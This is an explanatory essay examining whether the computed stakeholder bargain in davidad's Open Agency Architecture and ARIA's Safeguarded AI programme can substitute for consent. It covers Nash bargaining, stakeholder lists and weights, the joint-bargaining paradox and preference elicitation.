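# Stakeholder bargaining in the Open Agency Architecture and whether it can stand in for consent

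## What the proposal computes and what it claims

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for building a very powerful AI system under tight limits. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad, introduced it in December 2022. People first agree on a formal model of the world and state the conditions they want the future to meet. AI systems then search for plans inside that model, and a program picks one by computing a bargain among the stakeholders, who vote on the result before anything acts in the real world.

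The proposal has a narrower purpose than running the world well. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) asked how to build an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI that escapes control and does irreversible damage, and nobody yet has an adequate defence. Dalrymple thought of the system as a stop-gap that would hold off catastrophe while researchers worked on the harder problem of building AI that humanity could happily defer to permanently. He believed this limited job did not require loading very much of human values into a machine.

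The name comes from Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, who contrasted two pictures of advanced AI. In one, a single opaque agent forms its own plans and carries them out. In the other, which he called an "open agency", some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others perform bounded tasks under supervision. Dalrymple took over this division of labour and added mathematics to it, namely formal models, proofs and the bargain.

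### From a world model to a deployed policy

The OAA separates modelling the world and eliciting preferences from planning, and planning from acting. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a model of its game, as evidence that such a separation need not reduce performance.

The process starts with an agenda-setting system, which would help human representatives agree on which principles and intended outcomes to consider. The choices could be very consequential. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives the example of stakeholders deciding whether to end the acute risk period with nanobots everywhere or with a very persuasive chatbot.

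AI services that Dalrymple calls modellers then draft the formal description of how the world behaves, and humans check it much as programmers review one another's code. Where the evidence does not single out one probability distribution, the model keeps a set of them, called a credal set, so that later stages can test a plan against the distribution least favourable to it. A version-control system records every edit, who has reviewed it, where people defer to each other and where they have accepted that they disagree. The stakeholders therefore do not need to share every belief about the world before the bargaining starts.

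A second group of AI services, the elicitors, helps people express what they want as conditions in the language of the world model. Each condition is called a desideratum. Kolly and Segerie's examples are that the system should not raise people's probability of dying and should not physically hurt them. Some elicitors look for futures that meet every stated condition but that people would still hate, which shows the stakeholders what their list is missing.

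Most desiderata in this scheme are prohibitions. Dalrymple wanted to write many of them as boundaries around people and other entities that the AI must not cross, and he accepted that this would limit what the system could do. It could work to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but it probably could not treat cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. He also wanted some positive guarantees, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A few desiderata describe the task itself, the intervention meant to end the danger.

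The next step is reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error against a score. It produces policies, which are rules that fix what the AI system does in each situation. Weighting the desiderata differently yields different policies, which gives the stakeholders a set of options to bargain over. A verified simulator supplies the training process with ways the current policy could go wrong, and a model checker tries to prove that the policy respects the desiderata with high probability in every version of the world that the credal set allows.

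The bargaining solver chooses from this menu. Its choice goes to review, where the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether the bargain is ready to deploy, either by weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

If they approve, a top-level policy goes into operation. It works at a high level of abstraction and delegates concrete jobs to narrow, short-lived policies. All of these policies have time limits. Kolly and Segerie describe reward functions that turn negative if an agent has not shut itself down by its deadline, which gives the operators a shutdown timer but not a shutdown button. The time limit for the top-level policy has not been settled. davidad suggested that the founding coalition might set it at "some number of decades", whereas Kolly and Segerie give a week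 as their example, a difference that matters greatly to anyone who does badly out of the bargain.

### The bargaining step

Dalrymple describes the solver in one highly technical sentence. The solver "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and then "selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution", using random numbers from a source that anyone can verify.

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to one stakeholder's preferences. Because a policy's outcome is uncertain, the relevant figure is usually expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Each policy therefore has a list of expected utilities, one for each stakeholder. The feasible set contains every list that some available policy, or some lottery between policies, can produce.

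A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy is better for at least one stakeholder and worse for none. Suppose there are three policies and no lotteries over them, and the policies give two stakeholders utilities of (8, 2), (5, 5) and (4, 4). The third is not Pareto-optimal, because both stakeholders prefer the second. The first two are both Pareto-optimal, even though the second stakeholder does much worse under the first, so Pareto-optimality doesn't determine how to divide the gains.

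To settle the division one needs a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set. Such rules generally need another input, the disagreement point: the utilities that the stakeholders are taken to have if they strike no bargain. The best-known rule is the one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Write *u*₁ for the first party's utility under a proposed outcome and *d*₁ for its utility at the disagreement point, and likewise for the others. Among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, Nash's rule selects the one that maximises the product of the gains:

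(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

For example, two laboratories might be dividing 100 hours on a shared computer, with each one's utility equal to the hours it receives. If neither gets anything without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0). When the first laboratory receives *x* hours, the product of their gains is *x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 50. If the first laboratory could instead secure 20 hours without a deal, while the second would still get none, the product becomes (*x* − 20) × (100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 60. The first laboratory gets ten more hours because its fallback is better, although the computer and what each laboratory wants are unchanged.

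Different people's utilities have no common unit, but when they are multiplied, the choice of units doesn't affect which division is chosen. If the second laboratory counted its time in minutes instead of hours, every product would be sixty times larger, and the same division would still have the largest product.

Dalrymple does not explain why he includes the random numbers, but they have a standard use in bargaining theory when a choice cannot be split. If one policy gives two stakeholders utilities of (10, 0) and the only other gives (0, 10), with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product of their gains is zero under either policy. A fair coin toss between the two policies gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25. A public source of randomness lets every stakeholder confirm that nobody rigged the toss.

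davidad does not say that the solver should use Nash's rule, and he specifies no disagreement point either. Other rules would divide the same gains differently. The mechanism was plainly unfinished: the roadmap in the April 2023 explanation has "having fleshed out the bargaining mechanism" as something still to do before AI laboratories could make formal commitments, expected in late 2024 or 2025. The model it points to is the S-process, a procedure for dividing grant money among applicants when several evaluators disagree about their worth.

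A person gives actual consent by communicating their own agreement when they could have withheld it. Hypothetical agreement is what a person would agree to under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has asked them. Legitimacy is the right to make and carry out a decision that binds others, which is separate from whether the decision is good for them. In the OAA, people discuss and agree at the agenda-setting stage and vote at the review stage. Between these stages, the solver uses estimates of what each stakeholder would gain.

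### What the authors claim for the bargain

Dalrymple made his fullest case for the bargain in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which he wrote. Asked whether the OAA makes governance easier, he said it offers "a concrete proposal for governance of a transformative AI deployment". Multiple stakeholders would supply independent goals and even different world models, and a bargaining solution would choose among the policies. He conceded that this does not directly govern AI research and development, but thought it would help there too.

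His main argument is that companies and governments racing to build advanced AI will find it easier to join a common project if they can see how its product would be governed, and that this would be better for everyone than the status quo. The argument assumes that decision-makers believe even the winner of the race runs a nontrivial risk of existential catastrophe, since a leader who expects to win safely has much less reason to accept a bargain. He stated this premise and was fairly optimistic that many decision-makers already accepted it or could come to.

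Dalrymple also thought that a government imposing an OAA-style system on developers could appeal to "fairness" and the public benefit as well as to technical safety. But he added that whoever imposes the system must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power, and he mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates. So by his own account, the case for fairness depends on a political choice made before the solver runs.

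Davidad's hope in the original post was more limited. He hoped that formal checking would become feasible early enough for switching to his strategy to be "a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition", meaning that every member of some group big enough to carry out the plan would be better off. This hope did not cover people outside the group.

Kolly and Segerie label one of their criticisms of the plan "political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment means giving an AI an objective that correctly captures what people want. As they describe it, the OAA does not solve that problem in general, but trains the AI on desiderata that stakeholders have negotiated. They expected the negotiation to be politically hard and listed what it would have to settle: who the stakeholders are (including countries, religions, companies and future people), who represents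 them, how much weight each one has, and how to estimate each one's losses and gains. They hoped that most parties would put humanity's survival first and that adversarial testing would expose harmful desiderata, but they still called the robustness of the approach uncertain.

One of the two co-authors was more favorable in a later review of the article. The reviewer still considered this the only plan that could produce an AI capable of a true "pivotal act", a drastic intervention that ends the acute risk period, and saw part of its added value in the chance of doing so "in a somewhat ethical/democratic way compared to other forms of pivotal acts". This claim is comparative, and people commonly picture a pivotal act as the work of a single developer, so almost any procedure with several parties and a vote would be more democratic. The reviewer also thought that the plan would probably not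 be ready in time, and worried most about the complete lack of prototypes.

Dalrymple and the two writers who explain his proposal present a computed bargain as a way to govern a dangerous technology. They suggest that rivals might accept the bargain and that it compares well with a race, but they don't claim that it is consent.

### From the OAA to Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his post calling it "largely outdated". By then he was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, and he referred readers to his thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. He stopped using OAA as a proper name but still considered the new programme an open agency architecture.

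The programme keeps the formal world models and the proofs but applies them to smaller objects. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that check whether another AI will stay within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. Stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, researchers would suggest bargaining solutions, and a go/no-go decision would precede each new deployment. He named the danger that makes this necessary: a recipe for AI that certifiably obeys arbitrary specifications will also obey ones in which the affected people had too little say. (The "Nash equilibrium" in the same thesis is a separate idea. It concerns whether rival powers would find it rational to take the slower and safer path together.)

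In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October, ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on "sociotechnical integration" (TA1.4). It listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the open problems, asking which mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders’ goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", and how to find, in a reasonable number of training iterations, the policy that implements a bargaining solution. Nearly two years after the OAA post, the choice of rule and the method of computing it were both still research topics. Of the six teams on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of TA1.4 grantees, Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick has the subject closest to the solver. Its project applies social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual preferences, to preferences about AI safety.

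The programme has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview, published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. He later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. The newest grants in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme give £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

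In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and moved the emphasis to making society more resilient. This makes the OAA's planned way of acquiring its parties less likely to work, since Dalrymple's roadmap had ended in an international consortium. Ammann still wants "quantitative bargaining solutions", now including cases where information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain, and she asks how the resulting choices can be legitimate with respect to the stakeholders they affect. Her test of success is that specifications should come defensibly close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is a standard of hypothetical agreement. Separately, she requires the institutions that use the results to have the legitimacy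 and accountability structures to act on them.

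## Who counts as a stakeholder, and with what weight

The bargaining solver needs a list of parties, and the OAA texts do not contain one. The candidates Kolly and Segerie listed, which also include ethnicities and generations, overlap. The same woman could count as a Nigerian, a Catholic, an employee and a member of her generation, or she might not count at all if only companies that build AI had seats. In his post, davidad writes of "human stakeholders", "human representatives" and a "founding coalition" without saying whether these are the same people. His later caveat about bargaining power includes citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, but these are ways of choosing spokespeople and do not specify whom the spokespeople represent.

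Nash's rule guarantees each party on the list at least its disagreement point. A party's weight affects how much of the gain above that minimum it receives. People who are not on the list have neither that minimum nor any weight, unless the desiderata protect them or somebody on the list cares about them.

A party might deserve a place in the bargaining because the project needs its cooperation or because the policy will affect it, and these two reasons produce very different lists of stakeholders.

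### Parties the project needs

The OAA tries to answer a question that comes from what davidad called the Neorealist Success Model. Under this model, a good AI strategy is a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", which he described as roughly a weighted majority of the AI decision-makers who matter strategically. He also hoped formal checking would bring such an improvement. Each member of the coalition compares the strategy with the default, the strategies decision-makers would otherwise follow. Members judge by their own actual preferences, assuming they are as well informed as they could realistically be.

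Suppose two governments and six companies control most of the computing power that a dangerous AI would need. A plan that all eight prefer to racing one another could pass this test, regardless of how it affects a third government or people with no influence over any of the eight.

Dalrymple's reason for the test is practical. If the powerful do not prefer a plan, somebody has to force it on them, and he thought this would take unrealistic governance victories. He was optimistic that negotiators could agree on strategies that pass the test, once such strategies become clear.

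Nash's floor provides another argument for a short list. Suppose two policies give three parties gains of (4, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 2) over their fallbacks. Now add a company that loses 1 either way because both policies would ban its only product. Neither policy, nor any lottery between them, keeps the company at or above its fallback, so there is no deal unless somebody finds a policy that compensates it. A list of eight billion people would almost certainly include someone in the company's position.

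Dalrymple offered the test as a standard for strategies, and he does not say that only coalition members should be stakeholders. In comments under the post, he imagined early trials where forecasters predict the results of actions and a broader group of stakeholders says how good each outcome is for them. But the coalition comes first, and its members need to satisfy only one another for the plan to go ahead. Outsiders then count as far as members care about them or fear their opposition. Weighting stakeholders by power helps explain why a bargain would hold, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to accept it.

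### Parties the policy affects

Democratic theory offers a different basis for the list of stakeholders, the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to face forces they have little or no control over.

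The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Closing a steelworks affects its suppliers abroad but doesn't bind or coerce them, so the principle gives them no say. Fortifying a border coerces foreigners as well as citizens, and the philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued that a state therefore owes both groups a democratic justification of its border policy.

A system that could stop anyone on Earth from building certain kinds of AI would affect and potentially coerce people everywhere, so the two principles count almost the same living adults as stakeholders. They differ over animals and people born after the system has shut down, because the system would affect both groups without ever giving them orders.

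Affected parties may still deserve unequal weight. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö describes two versions of the all affected principle. One gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part, whatever their stakes, and the other makes influence proportional to stakes. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a method of aggregating interests.

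Nash's rule doesn't give people influence in proportion to their stakes. The units of utility make no difference to the bargain, so if one party's survival is at stake and another has only a mild preference, the first gets no extra weight for that. If stakes should count, somebody has to build them into the weights, which requires the comparison between people's utilities that the rule otherwise avoids.

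Both principles also become circular when people use them to draw up a list, because a group cannot vote on who may vote until somebody has decided who is in the group. Frederick Whelan set out this "boundary problem" in 1983, and Arrhenius, in a paper on the problem, notes that people had written little about it before Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl. *Democracy for the 21st Century* (2015) gives the example of a treaty to end the conflict in Northern Ireland. The electorates of Northern Ireland, the United Kingdom and the whole island of Ireland could well give different answers, and before a vote could settle which of them should decide, somebody would have to choose who votes on that.

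The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle is circular in another way, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who decides. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a say in nearly everything.

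In the OAA, the agenda that stakeholders choose helps determine who is most affected. If they drop the nanobots and keep the persuasive chatbot, the people most affected will be those most exposed to persuasion, who may have had no part in choosing the agenda.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute applied this kind of argument to AI in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He divides the design of any AI that follows society's values into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how designers find out what those values are) and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that designers must make all three at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out". A procedure can reconsider who has standing, but how it does so depends on who set it up. His example is women's suffrage, which began when men voted for it.

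Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws on Baum and agrees that social choice processes seem unable to settle questions of standing. Kevin Baum (a different author) and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that combining people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often opaquely. In the OAA, one place they could move to is the list of stakeholders, and the version-control record would contain no objection from a group left off it.

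This argument counts against anyone who presents the solver as a way to avoid choosing who has standing, which Dalrymple does not do. It doesn't favour an AI whose designers dictate its values, since whoever picks the values is then the only person with standing, as Seth Baum himself points out.

### How the list divides the gains

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are dividing one unit of a resource. Each person's utility is the amount they receive, and nobody gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule maximises the product of the three shares, which is largest when the shares are equal, so each person gets 1/3.

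If Ana and Ben instead enter as a single party that splits its share equally between them, the solver gives each of the two parties 1/2. Carla's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while Ana's and Ben's shares each fall from 1/3 to 1/4, even though nobody's preferences or fallback has changed.

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. When *m* out of *n* people form a bloc in this example, each member gets 1/(*m*(*n* − *m* + 1)), which is less than 1/*n* unless the bloc is one person or everybody.

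Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, proved a general version. They extended Nash's solution to coalitions by treating each one as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. Forming a coalition is then unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, showed that several other proposed rules coincide with this solution for bargaining problems of this kind, so the result doesn't depend on one formula.

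Conversely, a party gains by splitting. If two companies each expect 1/2 and one of them enters as three subsidiaries, there are four parties with 1/4 each, and the company that split controls 3/4.

The list of parties also matters when a policy applies to everyone together, as OAA policies mostly would. Suppose a policy sets the fraction *x* of a safety budget that goes to preventing pandemics, with the rest going to cybersecurity. Two parties care only about pandemics and a third cares only about cybersecurity. If all three enter separately, the solver maximises *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 2/3. If the two allies enter as one party, it maximises *x* × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1/2.

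Human bargainers may not behave this way. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports a three-player experiment in which two players could negotiate with the third separately or form a joint venture. The theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one player had an interest in the joint venture, but the players bargained collectively a significant amount of the time. Collective bargaining reduced the third player's payoff and had no significant effect on the partners' payoffs, compared with separate bargaining. A solver would follow its formula exactly, so the people who draw up its list of stakeholders cannot assume it will treat blocs as human negotiators do.

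Chae and Heidhues found that, in theory, forming a bloc can also benefit its members when they can achieve something without the others. AI companies that could run their own project are in this position, unlike most of the people the project would affect.

The usual remedy is to give the parties weights. The weighted Nash rule raises each party's gain to a power *w* before multiplying:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*w*ₙ

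When the parties divide a fixed sum and have fallbacks of zero, each party's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Moving a tiny amount from one party to another raises the receiver's term in the product by a proportion equal to the amount times *w*/*x*, where *w* is the receiver's weight and *x* is its current share. The giver's term shrinks in the same way. At the maximum no such transfer can increase the product, so *w*/*x* must be the same for everyone. If the fallbacks are above zero, each party first receives its fallback, and the parties divide the rest in proportion to their weights. This proportionality is exact only when each party's utility is the amount it receives.

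With a weight of 2, Ana and Ben's bloc gets 2/3 and the paradox disappears. Other weights are possible. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, start from a consistency axiom and a few other conditions and arrive at a whole family of solutions, in which the bargaining power of a group with *c* members is proportional to *c*^α for some constant α of zero or more. Applied to the example, four values of α give these shares:

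| α | Weight of the bloc | Ana and Ben, each | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 29% | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 20% |

People lose by joining a bloc when α is below 1 and gain when it is above 1. Only α = 1, which weights blocs by population, makes the grouping irrelevant here. Chae and Moulin's axioms allow every row of the table, so the solver's designer needs another reason to choose one.

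In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) models population weights as chances to have a proposal considered. He draws on Chae and Heidhues's explanation of the paradox, that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. In his model, a randomly chosen member of each coalition makes a proposal, the other members vote on it, and one coalition's proposal is then selected at random to put to everyone else. If every coalition has the same chance of selection, members of large coalitions are less likely to have their proposals considered. Vidal-Puga instead makes the chance proportional to the coalition's size.

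He tests the change on a three-person economy in which private information limits what two partners can achieve by themselves. Each partner expects a payoff of 109/96 when bargaining alone. Bargaining as a unit lowers this to 108/96 if coalitions have equal chances, and raises it to 112/96 if their chances increase with size.

The change has a drawback, which Vidal-Puga discusses. Suppose two players can earn 1 together and nothing apart, so each expects 1/2. A third person who adds nothing to any group now joins player 2. Vidal-Puga's formula gives player 1 only 1/3, player 2 7/12, and the newcomer 1/12. Player 2 gains by signing up someone who contributes nothing. Economists often require that such a person make no difference, but Vidal-Puga disputes this, arguing that even a player who contributes nothing may have bargaining power.

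Economists call someone who adds nothing to a coalition a null player, and the dispute over null players repeats the disagreement about who belongs on the list of stakeholders. Most of humanity adds nothing to a coalition that can end the acute risk period unaided. If places and weights depend on contribution, these people should get nothing, but the all-affected principle gives them a claim because they have to live with the result.

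### Parties who cannot speak

Some affected parties cannot state preferences. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. He thinks leaving children out may not make a huge difference as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future generations are at greater risk from being left out, because people tend to value future events and people less than present ones.

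Suppose two living parties are dividing 100 units of a resource that does not renew itself. If future people are not counted as stakeholders and neither living party cares about them, each party takes 50 units and nothing is left. A representative of future people with the same weight as each living party would secure a third of the resource for them. But future people could vastly outnumber the living. If weights followed population and the representative had a weight of 98 against 1 for each living party, future people would get 98 units and each living party would get 1.

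No one can fix the number of future people in advance, because it depends on the policy. Weighting groups by size also gives people a motive to change those sizes. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could try to alter the values an AI collects by altering society itself, even through fertility policy or genocide. If AI systems had standing, someone could change the numbers more simply by making many copies of them.

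Absent parties can be represented through what Seth Baum calls proxy measurement, in which someone who can be present describes the views the absent party would have. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) likewise suggests that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. This gives considerable power to whoever appoints the proxy. A finance ministry and an environmental group would probably attribute different preferences to the people of 2200, who cannot correct or dismiss their proxy.

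The political theorist Ben Saunders rejects giving every affected party a vote. He argues in *Defining the Demos* that democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and many beings with interests are not agents. He would focus on what the people who decide may permissibly do to everyone else.

The OAA is well suited to this approach because most of its desiderata are prohibitions. A rule against physically harming children or animals protects them without anyone having to guess their utility functions. However, such a rule gives them only a minimum level of protection and no share of the gains, and the listed parties still decide what to prohibit.

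### Population weights and random assemblies

Weighting stakeholders by population is probably the best reply to the objection that the list is arbitrary. Suppose countries of 90 million and 10 million people divide a fixed sum. If the countries have equal weight, each person in the small country gets nine times as much as each person in the large one. Weights of 90 and 10 remove the difference, and redrawing the border would no longer change anyone's share.

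Floors protect groups better than they protect the people inside them. Suppose a policy gives 90 of a country's 100 citizens a gain of 2 each and the other ten a loss of 5 each. The country's average gain is (180 − 50)/100 = 1.3. If the solver scores countries by their average, the country stays above its floor while ten of its citizens fall below theirs. Grouping people makes a deal easier to reach partly because it hides such losses.

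A randomly selected assembly avoids leaving the choice of spokespeople to governments. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect and suggest asking a representative subset when asking everybody is impossible. Their alternatives include elected assemblies and delegation. They want the subset's feedback to produce an AI close enough to the one that everybody's feedback would have produced. That aim is checkable, but it requires someone to have already decided who "everybody" is.

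Random selection can also miss small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member in an assembly of 100. This matters a great deal under Nash's rule, because even one member would have had a floor. With 500 members the chance falls below 1%, but it becomes much more likely that no policy meets all 500 floors. Organisers can instead reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups qualify.

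The assembly might also enter the bargain as one party, as Dalrymple seems to envisage in the caveat. Suppose it represents all of humanity and bargains alongside five companies and four governments. With equal weights, it would receive a tenth of a fixed gain. It would need a weight of 9, against 1 for each other party, to receive half. So including a citizens' assembly doesn't make the bargain democratic unless the assembly also has enough weight.

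Because the OAA's bargain is a computation, its operators could run it with several lists of stakeholders and sets of weights, such as one party per country, parties weighted by population, or proxies for future people. If every run produced the same policy, the dispute over who belongs on the list would matter much less. If the results differed, the stakeholders would know who gains from the list they had chosen. Somebody would still have to decide which lists to try, but that decision would be easier to challenge than a single list never compared with others.

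## How stakeholders' preferences are obtained

Once the OAA has its list of stakeholders, the solver needs a number for how good each policy is for each of them. Few people could supply such numbers, so the solver has to compute them from the desiderata that people state with the elicitors' help.

### Why dialogue

AI researchers have often tried to infer what people value from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes somebody's actions and looks for a reward function, which scores each situation, that would make those actions sensible. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine work together, and the person can act in ways that teach the machine. Dalrymple proposed relying mainly on "linguistic dialogues" instead, and storing the results in a form that people can read and check.

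Behaviour alone is weak evidence of what somebody wants, whereas in a dialogue one can ask them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples better, but a function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits the evidence equally well. The paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that favouring simple explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out the theory that people are trying to make themselves worse off.

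Dalrymple gives a different reason. He thinks a stop-gap needs to capture few human values, perhaps only a short list of things that must not happen. His Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that there is a set of features of the future that humans can understand and accessible technology could keep near zero, and that keeping them all there would make existential safety very likely.

People can dictate a short list and check it. Dialogue loses much of this advantage if the hypothesis is wrong and the list runs to thousands of conditions. Dalrymple expects formal specifications to be large, but he hopes that good concepts will keep them compact and that people can review them in the same way as the world model. He warns that reading an AI assistant's summary is no substitute for understanding the formal text.

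### From a sentence to a condition

One of the desiderata mentioned earlier was that the system should not raise people's probability of dying. In a world model, this has to become something like

P(person *i* dies within time *T* | policy) − P(person *i* dies within time *T* | no action) ≤ ε

for every person *i* and every probability distribution in the credal set. Ammann mentions a bound of this kind, on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, as an example of a specification.

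The original sentence contains neither *T* nor ε. If ε is zero, almost no policy that has any effect will pass. If ε is one in a million, a policy affecting eight billion people could cause 8,000 expected deaths and still pass. Unless the elicitor asks the person who made the request about ε, someone else will choose its value.

The adversarial elicitors are supposed to catch bad translations. Suppose a stakeholder asks only that nobody's risk of death should rise. An elicitor describes a future in which the system keeps everyone indoors, and the stakeholder adds a condition about freedom of movement. The elicitor then finds a future in which people go where they like but machines record every conversation, and the stakeholder adds another condition.

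Stakeholders make these objections themselves, so this step is closer to real agreement than anything the solver does later. However, the elicitor must first guess which futures people would reject. If it wrongly classes a future as harmless, the stakeholder never sees it and cannot object.

Desiderata also need updating, because they refer to parts of a world model that keeps changing. Dalrymple's version-control system for preferences would therefore "rebase" them, a software term for moving unfinished work onto a newer version of the underlying code. Suppose a stakeholder has capped the probability of a pandemic at 1%, and the modellers then replace "pandemic" with two variables, one for natural outbreaks and one for engineered ones. If the system applies the 1% cap to each variable separately, the total risk can approach 2%. An AI service could make this change instantly, but the stakeholder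 agreed to the old wording. The log could mark the new wording as unreviewed, but Dalrymple doesn't say whether the solver may use an unreviewed condition.

Dalrymple and others later planned a simpler prototype. Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, suggest collecting people's preferences about actions directly, without a world model. The system asks people which features of a decision they care about, proposes a way to measure each feature, and lets them weight the features with sliders.

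Suppose a town is dividing a budget, and a resident names two features, fairness and money for the library. The system measures fairness by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, and counts the library as funded if its grant reaches a threshold. Plan A spreads the money evenly and scores 0.9 for fairness, but the library falls just short of the threshold and scores 0. Plan B scores 0.5 for fairness and 1 for the library. The sliders start at equal weights, which gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.75. A wins only if the resident puts more than 71% of the weight on fairness.

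The interface immediately shows how each change of weights alters the ranking, which probably helps people notice when the result is not what they meant. But A's score of zero for the library comes from a threshold the system proposed. And a resident who never touches the sliders gives the two features equal weight without deciding to.

### Models that vote for people

The solver could use a preference that a stakeholder stated, a prediction of what she would say, or an estimate of what she would prefer after learning more. Only the first records something she said. Suppose Leila tells an elicitor that she would put up with a one-day power cut to stop somebody from training a dangerous AI. The solver also has to score a policy that risks a week without power, which nobody has asked her about. A model fitted to her other answers predicts that she would reject it. After a month of reading and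 arguing about the danger, she might accept it, and the designers could try to estimate that view instead.

The solver will have to compare far more policies than stakeholders could answer questions about, so it needs some way to predict their preferences. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) provides a small precedent, based on a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and matches it to organisations that can use it. Employees made the matches by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

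The researchers recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and several other factors. A program then fitted a weight to each factor, so that a recipient's score was the weighted sum of its factors. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. They later compared decisions made by the fitted model and the one they had written, and picked whichever model represented them better.

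For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A recipient ranked *k*th out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points. If one model ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, against 2 for A and 1 for C. The charity's staff see the ranking and an explanation before they decide.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident in their models. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without losing efficiency. An earlier account of the project, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), reports that the models predicted choices between pairs with roughly 90% accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they come from one charity and a few dozen volunteers at most, and only 15 of the 23 participants in the 2019 study completed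 all the individual sessions. The people who ate the food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

A participant who picks a model after seeing its decisions has not only answered questions but authorised the model, much as one appoints a proxy, and has a fair idea of how it will allocate food next week. A stakeholder in the OAA would have a much poorer idea of what their model would do, because it would be judging futures unlike anything in the questions it was fitted to. The model must also capture more than the food charity's did, because a bargaining solver requires a measure of how much better one policy is than another, while the Borda rule uses only the order of the options.

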